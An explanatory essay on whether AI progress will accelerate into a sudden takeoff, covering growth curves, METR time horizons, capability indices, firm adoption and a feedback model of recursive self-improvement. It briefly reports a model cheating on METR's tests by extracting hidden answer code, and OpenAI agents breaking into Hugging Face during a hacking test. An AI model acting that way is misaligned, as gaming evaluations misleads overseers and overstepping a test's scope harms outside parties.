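# Will AI progress accelerate into a sudden transition, and how long is the gap before it?

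## What do acceleration, a sudden transition and the gap before it mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff, or sudden transition, is a change from roughly today's pace of progress to a far faster one within months or a few years. People who expect one usually argue that AI systems might come to do most of the research that produces better AI systems, and that the better systems would then do that research even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If the loop were strong enough to keep progress accelerating without added human effort, the result would be an intelligence explosion. The gap is the time between now and the start of a sudden transition, if one comes. AI could instead keep improving at a pace that people and firms can follow, or its progress could slow down.

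### Fast, exponential and accelerating progress

Fast, exponential and accelerating progress are different things. Fast progress means a high rate, which can be constant, as when a series of models gains ten points on a test every month. Exponential progress means multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the doubling time stays constant. Acceleration, in the sense that matters for a takeoff, means that the doubling time shrinks. The last two are easy to confuse because an exponential curve gets steeper on ordinary axes. Its absolute gains grow, but its proportional growth rate stays the same, so someone who has planned for a doubling every six months has no reason to be surprised by the next one.

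A capability that doubles every 6 months doubles four times in two years, reaching 2⁴ = 16 times its starting level. If instead the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (5.4 months, then 4.86, and so on), the first *n* doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. Setting that total to 24 months gives *n* ≈ 4.85, or about 29 times the starting level. As *n* grows, the total approaches 60 months but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings would occur before month 60.

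| Months from start | Doubling every 6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| 24 | 16 times | 29 times |
| 36 | 64 times | about 415 times |
| 48 | 256 times | about 40,000 times |

The claim that AI progress is accelerating doesn't imply a mathematical singularity, such as the infinity at month 60. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes progress would actually reach infinity. The usual view is that some limit takes over first, much as exponential growth in nature tends to turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate keeps rising with the quantity that grows, so that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that such growth would last. Progress can also accelerate without being hyperbolic.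 Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually overtake every exponential curve but stay finite at every date.

In the first row of the table, after one year, the two curves stand at 4 and 4.3, and few measures of AI are precise enough to tell those apart. Real data show the same problem. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, and compared three curves through the results. The exponential accounted for 87% of the variation, the hyperbola for 82% and a straight line for 46%. The date at which the hyperbola reached infinity also varied widely when the researchers refitted it to resampled data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to a related set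 of measurements and found that its turning point had already passed, which would mean that progress had begun to slow. They wrote in February 2026, before most of that year's models, and their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than to offer their own. Fitting curves to a few years of data can rule out a straight line but not much more, so the argument has to rely on evidence about what is causing the progress.

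An acceleration can also be hard to see on a chart. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line looks fairly straight, but revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10, so total growth could speed up even if neither company's growth rate rose.

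Two other patterns can pass for a continuing acceleration. One is a single bend, where progress moves from one steady rate to a higher one. *METR Time Horizons* describes something like this in a measure of task length that grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after, and it forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The other is a jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of past progress it delivers at once. Even after a ten-year jump, progress could return to its old rate the next day. AI Impacts found no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI, but a sudden transition doesn't require one, because smooth progress can also be steep enough.

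### Good's argument and Christiano's test

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. As quoted by Gizmodo, he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

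Good's argument gives no reason why the second machine should take less time to build than the first, or why the improvements shouldn't get smaller with each round until they stop. It also starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of AI involvement, including cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and AI helps. SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous website that logs predictions about machine intelligence, quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but its failure doesn't refute his argument, which implies little about timing.

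In February 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to judge takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

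On a page for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for periods in history when growth was too fast to count as slow in this sense, and found only two. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years without ever having doubled in four thousand. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records from that far back are thin, and two uncertain cases in twelve thousand years are a weak basis for any forecast.

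Authors also use these terms differently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A transition that takes three years is moderate for Bostrom, may well be slow for Christiano, and is sudden by the definition at the head of this section. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem with the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual if one moves a millimetre at a time but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

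World output has a more serious flaw as a yardstick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve step by step for years while making up too small a part of the economy to show in the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows fourfold every year, while the other 99% grows at 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, yet no earlier four-year stretch doubled it. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

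Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", rejects economic growth as a yardstick. His main view is that growth stays at around 5% a year until a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone, so there are no years of explosive growth for economists to record. Someone who finds that scenario unlikely could still accept that economic statistics might give no warning.

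### Which transition?

"The transition" can therefore refer to at least three different events. It can mean the automation of AI research, when AI systems do the work of an AI company's own researchers. It can mean the arrival of AI that does every kind of desk work better than human experts. Or it can mean the jump in economic growth used in Christiano's test. These events may happen at different times, so the length of the gap depends on which one is meant.

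*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between an "Automated Coder" and AI that surpasses human scientific ability in all fields. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Reaching the halfway mark on the model's capability scale takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about 3. These figures are settings of the model, not findings. For instance, one assumption is that research with the same computing power runs ten times as fast at the end as at the start. On those settings, two people who agree on every date could still differ by a year and a half on how long the gap is, if one ends it at the start of this period and the other at the end.

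Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Astral Codex Ten gives his estimate of its length as about three years. Because this takeoff begins while people still do most of the work, the gap before it is shorter than the gap before full automation, by about three years on that estimate.

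A single recent forecast shows the same spread. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. Patel's gap is therefore a couple of months on the first meaning, but could be more than three years on the second.

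### The two common yardsticks

Most of the evidence about pace comes from two measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised one of them, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI model on the same tasks, and find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. That length, in human working time, is the model's 50% time horizon. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI takes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was easy enough for the 2019 model GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but human time puts both on one scale, at about two seconds and about 50 minutes.

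The tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Hardly any involve dealing with other people. METR rated the messiness of the longer tasks out of 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results held up fairly well across the levels of messiness in the set, which is some reassurance, but they may not hold for messier tasks. The longest tasks are 16 hours, which limits the time horizons they can measure. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability at tasks of this kind, which a system could reach while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

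A capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, so that the series can continue when models have mastered the older tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI. The main weakness of both is the benchmarks they rely on. Salvaggio argues that benchmarks favour problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and that AI companies now train their models on such problems, so the scores may rise faster than ability at work that nobody can mark right or wrong.

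An index point is also an odd unit, which Ord compares to a chess rating point. A steady gain in chess rating is the same thing as exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent, so progress can look steady or explosive depending on which of the two is plotted. The usual solution is to compare a trend with its own past, as METR did for Anthropic in November 2026 when it put the recent growth of the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Even then, the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are chosen and how they are analysed, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

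### Why the gap matters to a founder

For a startup founder, the gap is the period in which ordinary plans for hiring, raising money and selling the company still hold. A founder who hires an engineer assumes that the work will still need one after the new hire has learned the product. A founder who raises enough money to cover two years of costs assumes that investors will still recognise the business by then and know how to price the next round. A buyer of the company has to look further ahead, because most of the earnings they are paying for will come years after the sale.

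Different transitions would break these plans at different times. Suppose the company sells scheduling software to dentists. Automated AI research would at first change little for it, except that the AI models in its own and its competitors' products would improve faster than anyone had planned for. AI that outdoes experts at all desk work would affect the company's staffing and perhaps make the company unnecessary, since a dentist's own AI system might write the software on request. A jump in economic growth would change what investors can earn elsewhere, and therefore what any buyer would offer for the company.

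So the founder needs to know which gap a forecast is about before comparing it with the length of a plan. A harder problem is that the steady and accelerating curves in the table above are 8% apart halfway through a two-year plan, but differ by a factor of more than six a year after it ends.

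## How fast is AI changing now, and can people and firms keep up?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known case that people can keep up with AI in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". His explanation was that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Someone living through it gets used to each step and starts to expect the next. Altman also thought that society adapts quickly, and would do so again even if whole classes of jobs disappeared.

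This argument works for a steady exponential but not for a curve whose doubling time shrinks, and Altman's own essay describes how that might happen. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, summarizes the process. AI improves research, the research produces better AI and robots, and those build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Altman wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be different if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month. So "gentle" describes how the change had felt by 2025 and how well he expected people to cope, without implying that the pace will stay the same.

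The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it wouldn't be. Altman also runs a company that benefits if the public stays calm. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence, which suggests that he expected superintelligence soon.

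### Four stages with four speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its full effect into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an editor that writes code. Next, early adopters use the product for simple things, such as making a small app. Finally, people and organisations change what they do to take full advantage of the technology, a stage he calls adaptation. In this example, that might mean software made to order for each user.

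A different constraint slows each stage. Invention needs ideas and computing power. A product has to work reliably, which can take much longer to achieve than an impressive demonstration. Adoption depends on buyers learning what the product is good for, and adaptation depends on firms changing their jobs, contracts and procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of factories, which gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

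If the four stages took one, two, five and ten years, the whole process would take 18 years. Doubling the speed of invention, the first stage, would cut that to 17.5. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think rapid progress in AI methods is weak evidence of how fast the economy will change. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine, they expect the use of AI to lag behind its abilities by decades.

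Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position in later essays. In May 2025 they argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is not a milestone, because no level of capability would lead to sudden impacts. That September they published a companion to *AI as Normal Technology*, explaining that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Some critics accept much of their timing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

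The comparison with electricity is weakest in the middle stages. Someone had to build, ship and install each electric motor, whereas an AI company can give all its subscribers a better model overnight. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about eleven weeks after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the old model's cost. A firm that already used the old model could get most of that gain by switching, but reorganising its work around the model would take as long as before.

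### How fast capability is growing

The four-stage argument doesn't determine the speed of invention, so it has to be measured. The most closely watched measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's January 2026 table lists a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

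The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January with a larger set of tasks and got roughly the results below. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

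In March METR corrected a mistake that had raised its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short. The pattern in the table fits either a continuing acceleration or a single speed-up around 2024. In its original paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a hyperbolic one, but the data covered only models released by March 2025.

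Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need for a task, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025. This could make progress in those years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since then.

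METR also treats its estimates of how long people take as exact, although many rest on a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's estimate for GPT-5, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks to 3 hours 34 minutes on its second. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

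Since spring 2026, the larger problem has been that the test can't reliably measure the most capable models. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. Progress could have sped up or slowed down since then without visibly changing the chart.

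Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new set of tasks, some far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, states that the time horizon on the original chart doubles every four months and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations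 of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him.

Epoch AI's capabilities index is less affected by ceilings. Its top score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is somewhat faster than Epoch's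 figure, but it covers little more than a year and OpenAI calculated it itself.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes a rule of thumb that links the two measures: each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, and at 16.4 points a year, every 111 days, or roughly four months in both cases. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested. Still, the public data fit a speed-up in 2024 followed by fast, fairly steady growth better than they fit continuous acceleration. METR's finding of a more recent speed-up inside Anthropic relies on Anthropic's own index.

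Even steady growth at this rate is hard for slow organisations to keep up with. If a firm takes 18 months to reorganise around an AI system and horizons double every four months, the best models will be able to do tasks about 23 times as long by the time the firm has finished. With a doubling time of seven months, the tasks would be about 6 times as long.

### Test scores and ordinary work

A 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two working days. METR compares models with skilled people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, and an employee who already knows the project would often finish much sooner. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another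 third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm has to try its own tasks to find out which group each belongs in.

Naam's main argument is that AI time horizons are far shorter in real work than on benchmarks. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers' use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends.

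The same company's data look quite different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

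So how much a firm gains from this progress depends on how it uses AI. A firm that can easily check the results and discard the failures has gained a lot since March, much more than one that needs four correct answers out of five. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder ones, OpenAI's success rates understate the progress.

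Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to usefulness. But this was a single round of tests of ability in late 2026, so it can't show how quickly the models are approaching the standard.

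### How fast firms are adopting AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. But adoption rarely grows at a constant rate, and the survey counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Over roughly the same eight months, a time horizon that doubled every four months would have quadrupled.

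Large firms are adopting AI faster, but most firms have yet to report an effect on profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of all firms reported any effect on operating profit, barely changed from a year earlier.

Software development is a useful test, because programmers adopted AI early and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Making a product also involves deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it, and those steps didn't speed up nearly as much. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a similar worry in July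 2025, asking whether AI could increase the production of research while slowing scientific progress.

These figures are good evidence that the economy absorbs AI slowly and that, at the present pace, ordinary firms are unlikely to change radically within a year or two. But the figures are weeks or months old by the time anyone reads them, and a firm that adopted agents in the spring may not see the effect on its profits until the following year, so the profit figures of August 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025.

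### Rules, security and education

People who think the pace is already too fast usually point to institutions rather than firms. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) described how requirements for independent audits of AI companies were slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Legislators who want to know how fast AI is advancing also have to rely on what companies choose to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

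Security has lagged more visibly. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. METR's findings about Anthropic have since raised doubts about whether safety measures can keep pace if AI systems start improving themselves with little human involvement, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

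OpenAI responded to the attack fairly quickly. The company reports that the researcher time documented for safety and alignment (work on making AI systems do what people intend) rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the July attack. This is a fair example for those who expect society to adapt, but OpenAI adapted after the damage was done. That works only if the damage is small enough to recover from and the repairs are finished before the next model arrives.

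Education may be the slowest to adapt. A student who started a three-year computing degree in September 2023 chose it when the leading model was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. When that student graduated in summer 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. Employers may still want the graduate, since most jobs involve much more than METR's tasks do. But neither the student nor the university could have planned the course around the tools graduates would use.

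### AI companies don't wait for the rest of the economy

AI capability can grow quickly even while most firms adopt it slowly, and AI companies can put a new model to use sooner than other firms. Their researchers need no sales visit, purchasing department or finished product, and they can start using a model before the public hears of it. iXBT reports that agents' daily output at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Among all US firms, adoption was rising by half a percentage point a month.

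People disagree partly because they are watching different stages of the process. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while people who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or disaster listen to people in the industry. Market indicators reflect what customers have adopted or what investors expect them to adopt. Someone inside an AI company sees the first stage, months before there is a product to sell.

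Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits invention as well as adoption. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed years of experience on real roads to make them safe, and more computing power couldn't replace that experience. The limit is weaker for AI research, much of which consists of writing programs, running them and comparing scores. But it still applies there, as METR's staff found when they rejected every evaluation that the models had designed.

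The normal-technology argument is therefore strongest as a claim about dentists, hospitals and factories. If research inside AI companies sped up sharply, its products would still have to pass through the slower stages, and surveys of ordinary firms might show little change for a year or more. A founder who waited for those surveys to show a change would learn of the transition after it had begun.

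## How would AI that improves AI make progress speed up?

An AI company can improve its models by using more computing power or by improving its software, meaning its algorithms, training data and training methods. Recursive self-improvement can speed up software progress, because better software produces models that are better at finding further improvements. But improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which of these two effects is larger.

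*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code. According to the paper, however, AI can take on a growing share of research without starting a sustained loop of this kind.

### From writing code to training a successor

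AI agents have advanced most at writing code. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, according to company figures in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* But code only improves a model if someone uses it in an experiment, such as training two small models that differ in one setting and comparing their scores. An agent can run this kind of experiment, keep the better setting and start the next experiment without waiting for a person.

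Using AI to improve AI works best when a computer can score the result. *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* (2026), an explainer in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI. The survey found only limited self-improvement, in fields such as coding and mathematics where a machine can check the answers. Its researchers warned that an AI system that marks its own work may reinforce its confident mistakes.

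Choosing what to try is harder to automate. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* takes its framework from an essay describing AI systems as far along in carrying out research but still limited in deciding which problems matter, a judgement researchers call taste. The evidence on AI systems' taste is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems attempting whole research projects showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

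AI has also begun to help train other models. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, OpenAI said it used GPT-5.6 Sol, with people still involved, to help post-train Luna, a smaller model. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of data into a useful assistant. But Luna ranks below Sol, and the loop requires a successor that does research better than the model that helped make it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published in October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

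### Help and full automation

AI has helped build AI for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that researchers already use each generation of models to write code for the next. But as long as people do some of the work, they limit how much AI can speed up the whole process.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI could do eight weeks of the work while people have to do the other two. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks, a fifth of the original time, and making the AI better at its part wouldn't shorten it further. If AI could also do the remaining two weeks of work, this limit would disappear and each better model could shorten the project again. The last tasks to be automated may therefore matter more for acceleration than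 the first.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use two milestones for this process. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, because the company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The two differ mostly in the ability to choose and interpret experiments. A company could reach either milestone and still keep its human staff, since rules or slow adoption may delay automation that is already possible.

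People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often just define it differently. METR (2026) noted in July that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask more narrowly whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power.

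### The feedback equation

The standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, can describe this loop. In the equation below, *A* is the quality of AI software, which doubles when the company can get the same performance from half the computing power. *R* is research effort.

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. With λ = 1, twice the research effort produces improvements twice as fast. With λ below 1 the gain is smaller, as happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

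growth rate = c · R^λ / A^β

More research raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. Suppose β is 1 and the company has a fixed number of human researchers. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4 months, the second takes 8 and the third 16. To keep the doubling time at 4 months, the company has to keep hiring.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

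Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes about 3.5 and the third about 3, and infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months in total. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table shows the months needed to reach each level when the first doubling takes 4 months and β is 1.

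| Software improves by | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 32 times | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| about 1,000 times | 23 | 40 | 121 |
| about 1 million times | 29 | 80 | 1,090 |

When *r* is 0.7, software never stops improving, but a million-fold improvement takes about 91 years, compared with less than two and a half years when *r* is 1.2. These results assume that the exponents stay the same.

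The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If β is 0.25 and λ is 0.3, *r* is still 1.2, yet each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 117 months instead of 31. These smaller exponents are closer to the ones researchers use. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from a λ of 0.6 and halves its effect because research also needs computing power for experiments. So even if *r* is above 1, the acceleration could take years to become obvious.

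### What would end the run

The model reaches infinity because it assumes that λ and β never change and that better software always yields more research. With *r* at 1.2 and β at 1, the 21st doubling takes about a week and the 41st about 11 hours. In those 11 hours, AI would have to find, test and apply an improvement as large as all the previous ones combined, on the same chips. A fixed set of chips can do only so many calculations a second, so no software can get unlimited performance out of them. As Davidson and Houlden put it, a basic calculator could never match a top human expert, however good its software.

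They estimate that when AI can fully automate AI research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI training with human learning. A human lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10²⁴ calculations, while training an AI system that can do AI research might take 10²⁸, so software that matched human learning would be 10,000 times more efficient. They then add gains beyond human learning, because people spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to any one job and never see the best possible teaching material. They admit that this second part involves a lot of guesswork.

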